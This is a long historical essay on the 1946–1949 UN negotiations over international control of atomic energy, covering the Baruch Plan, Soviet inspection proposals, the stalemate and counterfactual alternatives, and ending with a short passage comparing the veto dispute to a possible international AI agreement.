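At the end of July 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission's committee on control asked a group of scientists, one from each of the twelve countries, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August and agreed to leave political questions to others. On 26 September they unanimously adopted a report, which the Commission later printed with its own. They found no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible".

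The scientists said only that nothing they knew ruled out control. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete", so most of its conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional". His reservation was reasonable, since the United States was still keeping its production methods secret.

The finding did lead the delegates to work together. On 8 October the committee on control unanimously accepted a Canadian proposal to work out what safeguards each stage of production needed. From mid-October, delegates and experts met informally about twice a week and went through seven kinds of installation, from uranium mines to reactors. By 13 December they had a draft on how to stop countries from diverting material from known plants or running secret ones. They had only begun to discuss what to do if a government seized a plant.

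This work was probably the most productive part of the talks. It let the delegates set aside the main dispute for a while, because inspectors would check a refinery's accounts in much the same way whoever owned it. But most of the delegates concluded from it that inspection would not be enough at the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and that the Authority would have to manage those plants itself. The Soviet reservation left Moscow free to reject that conclusion.

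### Molotov's fifth point

On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He urged them to replace the delegation's "passive defense" with something more active. He said the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. The historian David Holloway describes this letter, and the cables between Stalin and Molotov that followed, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020).

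On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway doubts that the timing was a coincidence. The next day, in a speech to the General Assembly, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". He also proposed a four-point resolution on disarmament that treated a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task, but the four points did not mention control.

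The Americans attacked this omission, and on 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it on 9 November but wanted the inspection of ordinary arms reductions kept separate from the inspection of atomic energy, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

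The fifth point was a change from June, when Gromyko had left every method of control for a committee to study. The Soviet Union now publicly favoured permanent inspection. But Molotov did not say what the inspectors could see, whether they could look for hidden plants, or whether they could start before the United States had destroyed its bombs. He told Stalin that the Americans were exploiting the gap. That tactical reason explains why he wanted the sentence in the resolution, but it does not show whether Stalin would ever have let the inspectors in.

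### December 1946

The new Soviet position made one agreement possible. On 2 December Molotov sent Stalin an American draft resolution on disarmament and recommended accepting it as a basis, with changes that would make the call to eliminate atomic weapons more urgent. Stalin agreed the next day, and the General Assembly adopted the result unanimously on 14 December. (Holloway credits the vote to the Assembly's First Committee, but the Commission's own report gives it to the Assembly.)

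The Assembly asked the Security Council to speed up its work on "a draft convention or conventions" that would create a system of control and inspection and include a ban on atomic weapons. The wording made agreement easier because it did not settle whether the ban or the controls would come first. The United States could read it as one treaty in which the ban depended on the controls, while the Soviet Union could read it as several treaties, with the ban first.

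Two weeks later the Commission had to choose between these readings. In November it had decided to report to the Council by 31 December, when three of its members would leave. On 5 December Baruch submitted the findings and recommendations he wanted in that report. The text that Gromyko cabled to Moscow included a small reassurance about sovereignty, that the Authority would interfere as little as possible in countries' economic plans and the work of their atomic agencies. Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussions on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals, and stayed out of the drafting.

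When he spoke again, on the day of the vote, he offered to go through the American proposals "item by item" and correct them, as Kihss reported. He wanted the Commission to start preparing the ban without delay. The Polish delegate, Oscar Lange, hoped for more conciliation among the great powers. Baruch insisted on a vote, and the Commission adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

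Baruch would have lost little by waiting a few weeks, because the American plan kept its large majority after Belgium, Colombia and Syria replaced Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands in January. Hurrying may not have helped him much either, since the Soviet Union could veto the report in the Security Council. But an item-by-item discussion would have forced Gromyko to say which parts of the control system he accepted, which he had avoided doing for six months.

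Baruch resigned within days. He was dissatisfied at having failed to win over the Soviet Union, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) by Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser. Goldschmidt's account is especially useful because he later came to doubt what his own side had done. Frederick Osborn, a business executive who had run the army's wartime education and entertainment programme, took over the daily negotiations until the Commission ended, but the American terms stayed the same.

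Outside the Commission, governments were already preparing for the talks to fail. The first Soviet reactor had started up on Christmas Eve, six days before the vote. In January 1947 Britain, which had just voted for international control, secretly decided to make its own bombs.

### The Soviet control plan of June 1947

In February the Council took up the first report. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that eight months had been lost because the Americans had made the ban depend on their own plan. He said a full control system would take time to design even if the work went smoothly, so countries should conclude the ban at once and keep working on the controls afterwards. On 10 March the Council sent the matter back to the Commission and asked it for a draft treaty.

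From March to September, Western diplomats and scientists worked out the majority plan in detail while the Soviet and Polish delegates watched and criticised. Early in June, Gromyko told the Council that international ownership was "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and a threat to countries' internal affairs. On 11 June, he gave the Commission an alternative. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947) is only five pages long, but it was the first Soviet text to describe a system of control.

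Under these proposals, countries would keep their own mines and plants. An International Control Commission, with the same member countries as the existing Commission, would recruit its own inspectors from many countries. They would visit mines and plants periodically, check the accounts, weigh and analyse the material, and ask governments for explanations. If they suspected a country of breaking the ban, they could carry out a special investigation. They could also recommend measures against violators to the Security Council.

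The table compares these proposals with the majority plan as Goldschmidt describes it. The terms for starting and for punishment come from the Commission's first report.

| Question | Soviet proposals of June 1947 | Majority plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the plants? | Each country | The Authority owns and runs those that could readily make bomb material; it licenses the less dangerous ones |
| Who owns the material? | Each country | The Authority, once the ore has left the ground |
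| How do outsiders watch known plants? | Inspectors visit from time to time | The Authority's staff run the dangerous plants and inspect the rest |
| How do they find hidden ones? | Special investigations when they suspect a violation | Wide rights to look for undeclared mines and plants anywhere |
| Who decides how much a country produces? | Its government, after hearing any recommendations | The Authority, by setting quotas |
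| What happens to a violator? | The control body makes recommendations to the Council | Punishment laid down in the treaty, with no veto |
| When does control begin? | After the ban is in force | In stages, under a single treaty that includes the ban |

Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that this was a new concession and deserved to be called a plan. He thought it would have had great influence a year earlier. He still did not expect agreement, but he put the odds at perhaps one in fifty, up from one in ten thousand.

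In reply to a written list of questions from the British delegate, the Soviets explained the limits of their concession. Inspectors would visit plants at varying intervals but could not stay permanently, because inspection would then "become supervision and management". They could carry out special investigations only when they suspected a breach of the ban. The ban would have to be signed and in force before countries concluded the treaty that created the inspectors.

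The last answer kept the main weakness of the Soviet draft convention, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs while the inspectors' powers were still under negotiation. The Soviet Union had now said what it would offer in that negotiation, which was some improvement, but nothing would have bound it to the offer.

### Why the majority rejected inspection alone

The Commission spent only a few meetings on the Soviet proposals. Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France, including Goldschmidt, then wrote a joint statement opposing them, which the majority endorsed on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two. The experts argued that the proposed system of control would not prevent countries from diverting material, had no effective means of finding secret activities, and did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also objected to the proposed sequence, calling it "completely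 unrealistic" to expect a country to give up atomic weapons without assurance that no one else could make them.

The worry about diversion arose because inspectors could not measure a plant's output exactly. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a declared plant produces 300 kilograms of plutonium a year and that inspectors can measure its output to within two per cent. The plant's operators could then divert six kilograms a year, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained, and inspectors who came twice a year would find no discrepancy larger than the expected measuring error.

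The Authority's staff would have held the keys, run the shifts and supervised the chemical separation every day, though they would not have measured the plutonium any better than visiting inspectors. A government that wanted the six kilograms would have had to bribe the foreign staff or steal from them, whereas under the Soviet proposals it could have given an order to its own plant manager. The majority was therefore right that ownership gave better protection than periodic visits. It is harder to say whether the difference was large enough to justify losing the agreement.

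Permanent inspectors might have narrowed the gap between periodic visits and international ownership. Inspectors who lived at the plant, watched the material move and reported to an international body would have given much of the warning that international managers could give, and the country would have kept its property. The Soviet Union refused permanent inspection, so this compromise had no strong supporter on either side.

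Hidden plants were a more serious problem for the Soviet proposals. Gromyko's text gave inspectors access to "any facilities" for mining and producing atomic materials, but they could ask to enter a plant only if they knew or suspected that it existed. A shortage in the accounts might arouse suspicion if a country had reported all its ore, but ore from an unreported mine would never appear in them. Under the majority plan, the Authority could look for undeclared mines and plants without first having a reason to suspect they existed.

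The Soviet government had a reason to refuse inspections even if it did not intend to cheat. Goldschmidt points out that it relied on keeping its factories and military sites secret to protect them from an American atomic attack, and inspectors searching the country would have learned where many of them were.

Soviet delegates also complained that the Americans had first presented inspection as the most effective method of control and then, when Moscow offered it, decided it was not enough. This was an unfair description of the plan, because the consultants had argued against relying on inspection long before Moscow offered it. But American officials had spent a year complaining publicly that the Soviet Union would not allow inspection, so the Soviet complaint sounded plausible.

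International ownership also made countries in the majority uneasy. They spent many sessions debating whether the Authority should own uranium still in the ground, and decided that each country should own its uranium until it was mined. Canada and Belgium, both major sources of uranium at the time, had a clear interest in that question. The Soviet Union, which was outvoted nine or ten to one or two, had more to fear from an international owner than either of them.

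In September 1947 the Commission sent the Council its second report, which contained the detailed version of the majority plan. *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials later compiled for the President, gives the vote of 11 September as ten to one, with the Soviet Union opposed. This tally omits one of the twelve members, presumably Poland. The Soviet Union had abstained on the first report, so its vote against the second was a sign that positions were hardening.

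Some of those who wrote the plan had stopped believing in it. By the spring of 1947 Robert Oppenheimer was convinced that the Soviet Union would never give up its secrecy, and he recommended breaking off the talks. According to Goldschmidt, the Americans never considered carrying out their plan without the Soviet Union, so they knew the work was unrealistic.

### Goldschmidt's second thoughts

Nearly forty years later, Goldschmidt wondered whether he had helped to throw away a unique chance. By then 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, promising not to acquire them and accepting inspection of plants they own. This was more or less what his joint statement had called unrealistic. The Soviet proposals of 1947 went further than the NPT in one respect, because they covered uranium mines.

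He did not think either great power would have given up the bomb in 1948. But he hoped that if the talks had been well advanced when the Soviet Union tested its bomb, they might have led to an agreement that left two countries with a few bombs each and kept other countries from getting any. He also thought the Soviet leaders might have felt safe making their offer because they knew the West would never accept a ban that came first.

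The comparison with the NPT helps the Soviet case less than it first appears. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and many of the others relied on an American or Soviet promise of protection, so a country that gave up the bomb in 1970 was not trusting inspection alone. Under the Soviet proposals, no country could lawfully have had a bomb. A country that cheated successfully would have faced no atomic retaliation, so inspectors would have had to be much more reliable.

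Later experience with inspections also supports the majority's second objection. Iraq joined the NPT and accepted inspections of its declared plants while working on a bomb elsewhere. The outside world learned how large the project was only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. Inspectors then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activities, which the majority had wanted in 1948.

Goldschmidt's regret is most convincing as a criticism of how the Commission handled the offer. His colleagues could have rejected the demand that a ban come first and still treated the inspection proposals as a place to start. They could have asked for permanent inspectors at plutonium plants, or for a fixed number of searches a year that needed no evidence. The Soviet Union might have refused, but the Commission would have found out how much inspection the Soviets would accept. Goldschmidt blames the majority's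 devotion to world government, and says that pursuing the better plan got in the way of a good one.

### Stalemate in the spring of 1948

On 17 May 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission admitted in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) that it had reached "an impasse". It said it had made the essentials of a control plan clear but could not write the draft treaty that the Council had asked for. It recommended suspending the negotiations until the General Assembly found that conditions had changed, or until the five permanent members and Canada found a basis for agreement.

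The vote was nine to two. Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own seat at the UN, had replaced Poland, so the Soviet side still had two votes. UN documents date the first report to 31 December 1946 and the third to 17 May 1948, though Wu dates them to December 1947 and 7 May.

When the UN Security Council discussed the failure of the talks in June 1948, Gromyko still insisted that a ban on atomic weapons had to come before controls. At the *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he said that governments had to decide what control was for before they imposed it. He argued that its only purpose could be to enforce a ban, so without a ban there would be nothing to control. He described the majority plan as an international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would run.

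Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian representative, illustrated the argument with a story about Chicago. If the city decided to stop the slaughter of cattle, he said, the simplest way would be to prohibit it and enforce the prohibition. The butchers, hoping to escape the ban, would propose that the city first control metal ore, then the factories that make butchers' knives, and only then consider when to protect the cattle.

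The joke explains why the American sequence looked to Moscow like an excuse. But a city inspector can tell whether a butcher has killed a cow, whereas a plant that makes plutonium for power looks much like one that makes it for bombs. Because governments could not rely on seeing bombs being made, they had a good reason to watch the ore and the plants.

On 22 June the Council voted on an American resolution to approve the Commission's reports. Nine members voted for it, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, and the Soviet vote was a veto. Canada's representative, General Andrew McNaughton, then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko argued that this was not a procedural question and that he could therefore veto it too, but he abstained, and the Canadian resolution passed by nine votes to none. "I kept my word and did not vote against the resolution,"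 he said, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948).

The Soviet veto kept the Commission in existence. The American resolution would have approved the recommendation to suspend the Commission, which both Soviet-side speakers opposed. Because the Council had rejected the resolution, Council president Faris el-Khouri of Syria ruled that the Commission was still responsible for preparing a convention. The Commission's members still disagreed as before, and the dispute moved to the Assembly.

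### Both treaties at once

The General Assembly met in Paris that autumn, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Early in October Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, proposed that the Commission prepare two conventions, one to ban atomic weapons and one to establish control, and that countries sign them and bring them into force simultaneously. At least on paper, this dropped the condition that the ban come first, which the Soviet Union had insisted on for more than two years. The statement the majority endorsed in April had objected to that condition as well as to the control system itself.

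The offer dealt with only one of the experts' four objections. Vyshinsky kept Gromyko's system of control, which provided for periodic visits but no general right to search. The majority thought this system would not work, and bringing it into force sooner would not have changed that.

It was also unclear what "simultaneously" would mean in practice. Even if two treaties took effect on the same day, technicians could dismantle a few dozen bombs within weeks, while inspectors would have to be recruited and trained before they could survey a country as large as the Soviet Union. Under the three-month deadline in the Soviet draft convention, the United States might have finished destroying its weapons before the inspectors had visited their first mine. The majority could have tested the offer by asking for a timetable that tied the destruction of bombs to the progress of inspection. For example,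 the Americans could have destroyed a quarter of their bombs each time inspectors finished a quarter of their first survey. This would have been a version of the American stages, with a fixed exchange at each step.

On 4 November the Assembly instead approved the majority plan, by forty votes to six, as the basis for an effective system of control. It also asked the five permanent members and Canada to find out whether they had any basis for agreement. The vote showed how isolated the Soviet Union was, but the forty governments could not put the plan into effect without Soviet agreement, because every state necessary to the plan's success had to ratify it.

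Later that month Soviet officials drafted instructions for their delegation on another part of the majority plan, the quotas. The Authority was to decide how much ore each country could mine and how much atomic material and power it could produce. Quotas would have kept any country from building up a stock large enough to be worth seizing. They would also have let a body with a Western majority cap the Soviet atomic industry.

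The draft directive stated that quotas were useless unless countries also prohibited atomic weapons, and the British and Americans disagreed, according to the summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The directive's position made sense for a country without bombs. Quotas on Soviet and American production would have preserved the American lead if the United States had kept its existing weapons. Eliminating those weapons first would have put the two countries in roughly the same position when the quotas applied. Soviet officials thus objected to quotas for much the same reason they had objected to the American stages, even though their government was now willing to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time.

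### How the talks ended

The six governments and the Commission each consulted in 1949 without result. On 29 July the Commission's chairman wrote to the Security Council, which took up the letter on 16 September, as the agenda in the UN Security Council's *446th and 447th Meetings* (1949) shows. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, but Truman did not announce the test until a week after the Council met.

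On 24 October the six governments reported that fundamental differences remained. The majority said this was because it put world security above national sovereignty and the Soviet Union did not. That was a fair description of the two plans, but it left out that the Soviet Union would have given up its sovereignty to an Authority in which its opponents had most of the votes.

The governments suspended the talks in November 1949. The majority plan had assumed that only the United States had bombs, plants and secrets to hand over in stages. After the Soviet test, its schedule would have had to cover two countries.

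## Would Stalin have accepted any version of the plan?

Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. He had made the bomb his government's highest priority ten months before Baruch spoke, and he did not want foreign inspectors travelling around his country. But the United States never offered him terms very different from Baruch's, so nobody can be sure how he would have responded to them. American leaders did not look very hard for an offer he might accept, and some of them saw advantages in a refusal.

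Soviet diplomats publicly objected to losing the veto, to the order of the stages and to international ownership. They also maintained, according to Atomic Archive, that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce other countries. These complaints were reasonable, but a government unwilling to accept any plan could also have raised them, so they do not show whether Stalin would have agreed to a version that met them.

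### A bomb "on a Russian scale"

The Soviet bomb project was small until August 1945. In May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the work, had asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme, a change the historian David Holloway describes in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In January 1946, the month the General Assembly created the Commission, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. "Ask for whatever you like," he said, according to a Carnegie Corporation article (1995) about Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*.

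The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of the country. Even so, by 1951 the atomic programme employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of whom were mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

All this shows that Stalin badly wanted a bomb if there was no agreement, but it is weaker evidence of what he would have done if there had been an agreement. A leader who hoped for a treaty would have started the same programme, because the talks might fail and a bomb project would give him something to trade. The United States kept building bombs while it offered to give them up, which does not by itself prove that the offer was insincere. Stalin also signed his decree long before there was any plan to accept or refuse.

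Holloway says the two priorities of Soviet policy were to build a bomb as quickly as possible and to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its own. Stalin did not expect an American attack in the 1940s. He thought another great war would come in twenty or thirty years, as it had after 1918, and he invested in rockets, radar and jet aircraft to prepare for it. He would therefore have needed a treaty he could trust until the 1960s or 1970s, whereas a leader who feared war the next year might gain a lot from one that lasted five years.

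He also seems to have worried less than many Western scientists about the dangers the treaty was supposed to prevent. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan as a precedent for governing later technologies, reports that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with larger conventional forces. In 1946 he told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He was partly bluffing, since he was spending enormous sums on building a bomb. But if he had little fear of an arms race, the plan's main benefit was worth little to him.

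### What the spies had already delivered

Soviet intelligence began collecting atomic secrets years before the negotiations. A British report that concluded a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied that design. Beria kept Stalin informed about at least some of this work. In 1945 he sent Stalin a report, published by the Cold War International History Project (1994), on an attempt to get information from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

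Espionage is poor evidence that Stalin would have refused a treaty. His agents were stealing secrets during a war, when there was no treaty to break, and governments often make agreements with countries they spy on. The spying matters more because it made the American offer less valuable. Stalin already had the design of the bomb, which was among the last things the United States would have handed over under its plan.

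Uranium was in much shorter supply. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough for the programme. A search party in Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the programme's early uranium came from Eastern Europe.

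Baruch's plan would have begun by putting the world's uranium under the Authority. If Stalin had agreed to it in 1946, he would have handed over his main new source of ore at about the time he found it. The plan would also have looked to him like another American attempt to control the supply of uranium. Groves was already secretly buying it up through the Combined Development Trust, and in December 1945 he claimed that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's output, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Soviet intelligence knew that the United States was trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands.

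The programme also needed help with production. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, but problems with plutonium delayed it until August 1949, and the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. American industrial know-how would have been very useful, but the American plan would have supplied it only after the Authority took over the ore and the plants, when the Soviet Union could no longer lawfully use it to make weapons. To a leader who wanted a bomb, the plan offered knowledge he had already stolen or could no longer use for that purpose, in exchange for control of the ore and plants he was short of.

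### What Gromyko remembered

About forty years after the negotiations, Gromyko said he was "certain that Stalin would not have given up the creation" of his own bomb. In his essay for the Wilson Center, Holloway quotes the remark from a biography by Gromyko's son Anatoly, published in 2009, twenty years after Gromyko died.

Gromyko was in a good position to judge, because he had presented the Soviet proposals and knew how little freedom his instructions gave him. His private admission also contradicted what he said in public. In an undated interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, he said that the Soviet Union was fighting for the abolition of nuclear weapons and would "never give up that struggle". Officials are usually more believable when they privately admit something that undermines their government's position than when they repeat that position.

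But Gromyko's memory was not perfect. In the same interview he described Robert Oppenheimer as Baruch's principal adviser, although Richard Tolman was Baruch's scientific adviser and Oppenheimer's group had declined to stay on. In the passage Holloway quotes, Gromyko does not mention any conversation in which Stalin said what he would have done. Gromyko may have inferred it from later events.

Gromyko also explained that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was why Stalin insisted on a bomb, he might have behaved differently towards a president who had started dismantling American bombs. But Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever Truman did, and Gromyko may have added this explanation because it made his government look better. His remark is good evidence that Stalin would have refused any offer he expected Truman to make, but weaker evidence about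 how he would have responded to an offer he did not expect.

In cables to Molotov in late 1946, Stalin approved a call for international inspection, but this is weak evidence that he would have accepted a version of the plan. Holloway points out that Stalin and Molotov could pay careful attention to the negotiations without thinking an agreement possible or desirable. A coherent Soviet alternative served Stalin's purposes even if nobody accepted it, because it made the American monopoly look less legitimate.

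### Did Washington want him to say yes?

The American government had not asked the Soviet Union what it might accept. According to Holloway, the two governments held no talks on the substance of atomic control between Hiroshima and June 1946. In Moscow in December 1945, Byrnes discussed atomic control only to arrange a commission. Only Americans drafted the plan, first the consultants and then Baruch's team, although Oppenheimer had warned Baruch's team that the proposed control system was incompatible with the Soviet system.

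Earlier American ideas had been even less realistic. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the Soviet Union might liberalise its government in return for atomic information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a complete misunderstanding of what Soviet leaders wanted. Stimson came to the same conclusion and dropped the idea in September 1945.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Byrnes at first treated the bomb as a trump card in negotiations with Stalin and Molotov. He turned to international control late in 1945, after finding that the bomb was not winning him anything. American leaders kept the weapon for its bargaining power, but the Carnegie Corporation article reports that they never worked out a clear strategy for using it to win concessions from the Soviet Union.

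Truman's intentions are harder to judge. He was interested enough in international control to put a serious proposal before the United Nations, but he lost interest around the middle of 1946, when he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. That July, less than a month after the offer, he wrote privately to Baruch about not throwing away "our gun."

Baruch was more confident than either of them. "America can get what it wants if she insists on it," he said. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude, from the work of several historians, that Baruch and his associates regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because without an agreement the United States would still lead in atomic weapons for decades.

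That preference depended on a bad estimate. Groves was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need ten or twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant had estimated in 1944 that the American lead would last three or four. If Baruch had believed Bush and Conant, he would have been comparing a weaker agreement with a monopoly that was about to end. He might still have refused to compromise, but he would have known he was giving up much more.

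A Soviet refusal could also be useful to Washington. Some officials hoped the negotiations would satisfy Americans who were frightened of the bomb, and that the public would blame Moscow if the talks failed. Ambassador Smith had recommended a wider offer partly for these reasons. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, arguing that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

This is probably too harsh. Most of the plan came from consultants who believed in it, and Baruch resigned disappointed that he had not won the Soviet Union over. If Stalin had accepted, the United States would have been under great pressure to hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that it could have stopped partway, because it gave up so little in the early stages. But a president who did that after the Soviet Union had opened its territory would have found it hard to justify. Baruch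 seems to have been sincere about the plan but much less interested in reaching an agreement on any other terms.

Stalin was therefore about right in guessing that Truman would not give up the bomb on terms the Soviet Union could accept, and Truman was right that Stalin was determined to build one. These judgements gave Truman a good reason to keep the bomb and Stalin a good reason to build his own. That makes it very hard to tell which of them would have refused even if the other had been willing.

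### Stalin, the bomb or the situation

Historians generally agree that the plan could not have succeeded, but they disagree about why. Holloway attributes this mainly to Stalin. When he began his book, he shared the view of Bohr, who had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Bohr hoped that the two sides would see the weapon as a common danger and cooperate. By the time Holloway finished, he no longer believed this, because he could not imagine Stalin or Truman thinking about the bomb in that way. He still thinks Truman should have spoken openly to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, but secrecy might have damaged relations less.

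Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more weight on the weapon itself. Skorobogatov's review of their 2008 book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, summarises their argument that the bomb shaped each government's foreign policy and its reactions to the other's. She finds the case compelling but expects criticism of any account that explains the Cold War by a single factor. Their work also supports the narrower point that, because only one country had atomic weapons, it was very hard for negotiators to design a transition in which both felt safe, and harder still as trust declined.

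Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They emphasise a problem that political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed in arms control generally. Inspectors must see enough to assure one side that the other has no secret weapons programme, but what they see may also show the first side where to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection system that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

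The Soviet fear had some basis. American generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In a book published in 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Carrying out such a threat would have required knowing where the plants were, and American planners had great difficulty finding targets. A Soviet general could reasonably have thought that inspectors would solve this problem for the Americans.

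The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. His death could have made an agreement possible if his own determination was the main obstacle. If the main obstacle was instead that inspection exposed the country to attack, his successors would have faced it too, although less suspicious men might have accepted more risk.

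Inspection seems to explain more. It accounts for the Soviet refusal to allow unrestricted searches even after Moscow had accepted inspection in principle, and it would have worried a much less suspicious government. But calling the rejection "overdetermined" is a strong claim when so much of the evidence comes from one side. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written far less about Soviet than American policy, and that the episode is a single case.

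### If Baruch had dropped the veto clause

If the plan Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 had left the Security Council's voting rules alone, Gromyko would have lost his most respectable argument, but he would still have objected to the independent Authority and to the order of the stages.

Later events suggest that this change alone would not have been enough. By the spring of 1948 the two sides were arguing mainly about ownership, inspection and timing, and they were no closer to agreement.

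The United States would have risked very little militarily. Henry Wallace argued in 1946 that the veto would become meaningless once a treaty was in force, because if one country broke it the others would be free to act, even by declaring war. He overstated the point, because without a veto the Security Council could have required every UN member to join an embargo. But the United States did not need the Council's permission to keep its army ready or to start building bombs again.

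The political risk at home was greater. Baruch had told the public that a treaty without certain punishment was worthless, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have become trapped by his own rhetoric. The Senate would have had to approve the treaty, and opponents could have quoted Baruch against it. Leaving the clause out from the beginning would have avoided this problem, though some senators would probably have asked for the clause anyway. Even if Moscow had still refused a plan without the clause, Bechhoefer could not have complained that the clause let Moscow refuse for the wrong reason.

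### If Washington had set a date to stop making bombs

A fixed date for ending bomb production would have answered an objection that the Soviet Union took very seriously. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. The United States could have promised to stop on the day the treaty came into force, and let the Authority's staff watch Oak Ridge and Hanford to confirm that it had.

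Wallace explained to Truman in July 1946 why the Soviet Union might want something like this. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium the country had. Under the American plan, Moscow would show both cards at the beginning, and the United States would then decide whether to go on playing. If the Americans had stopped production on a fixed date, they would have given something up at the same time.

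But the existing American bombs would have remained, and so would the survey of Soviet territory and the Authority's control of the ore. Stalin wanted to reduce the American diplomatic advantage and to get a bomb, and a halt would have helped him only with the first. He might well have welcomed a halt and then delayed the survey for as long as he could.

The longer that went on, the more bombs the United States would have given up. By the official count, a halt through 1947 would have meant only four fewer bombs. But by the end of 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test, the United States would have had no more than nine bombs instead of 170. The Authority's measurements would also have revealed how small the stockpile was, which even American war planners did not know. One plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force could use 196 bombs.

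The United States could have limited the risk by making the halt expire after a year unless the survey had begun. Stalin would then have had to choose between letting the surveyors in and seeing American production resume. Washington would have made about four fewer bombs, but it would have learned much more about his intentions from that choice than from anything Gromyko said in New York.

### If inspectors had replaced the international owner

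The third change would have left mines and plants in national hands and relied on inspectors, which would have removed the Soviet objection to foreigners running part of the country's economy. In 1946 Skobeltsyn predicted that any controlling organisation would "in reality" probably be American. An inspectorate with a Western majority might also have been biased, but it could not have decided how much power Soviet reactors produced.

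This counterfactual has the most evidence, because the Soviet Union proposed its own version in June 1947. Moscow was willing, at least on paper, to accept periodic visits to plants it had declared. Agreement would probably have stopped there, because Moscow wanted searches elsewhere only when there were grounds for suspicion, and at that time it wanted the ban to come first.

Washington would have risked the diversions and hidden plants that the Commission's experts warned about in 1948. But the actual Soviet programme had 200,000 people mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and its size suggests that inspectors who could travel freely would have had a good chance of noticing something. A slower programme might have been much smaller, though, and the Soviet terms would not have let inspectors travel freely.

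If Washington had made all three changes together, Stalin would have kept his veto and his plants, and American production would have stopped. The main demand left would have been unrestricted searches of Soviet territory, which would have ended any secret bomb programme and shown foreigners where the country's military factories were. He had strong reasons to refuse this demand even from a government he trusted more than Truman's. He would most likely have accepted the halt in principle and argued about the searches until Kurchatov had finished the bomb.

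## Would an AI agreement meet the same dispute over punishment and the veto?

An AI agreement would face the problem that caused the dispute of 1946, though it would probably not repeat the dispute itself. The United States and China lead in AI, and each has a veto in the Security Council. In 1946 the United States could offer to give up its veto because it expected to win the votes. Neither country could be sure of that today, so both would have reason to keep a veto, and a detailed draft agreement published in November 2025 lets them. Punishing either country would then be as hard as punishing the Soviet Union would have been.

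### Who draws on 1946

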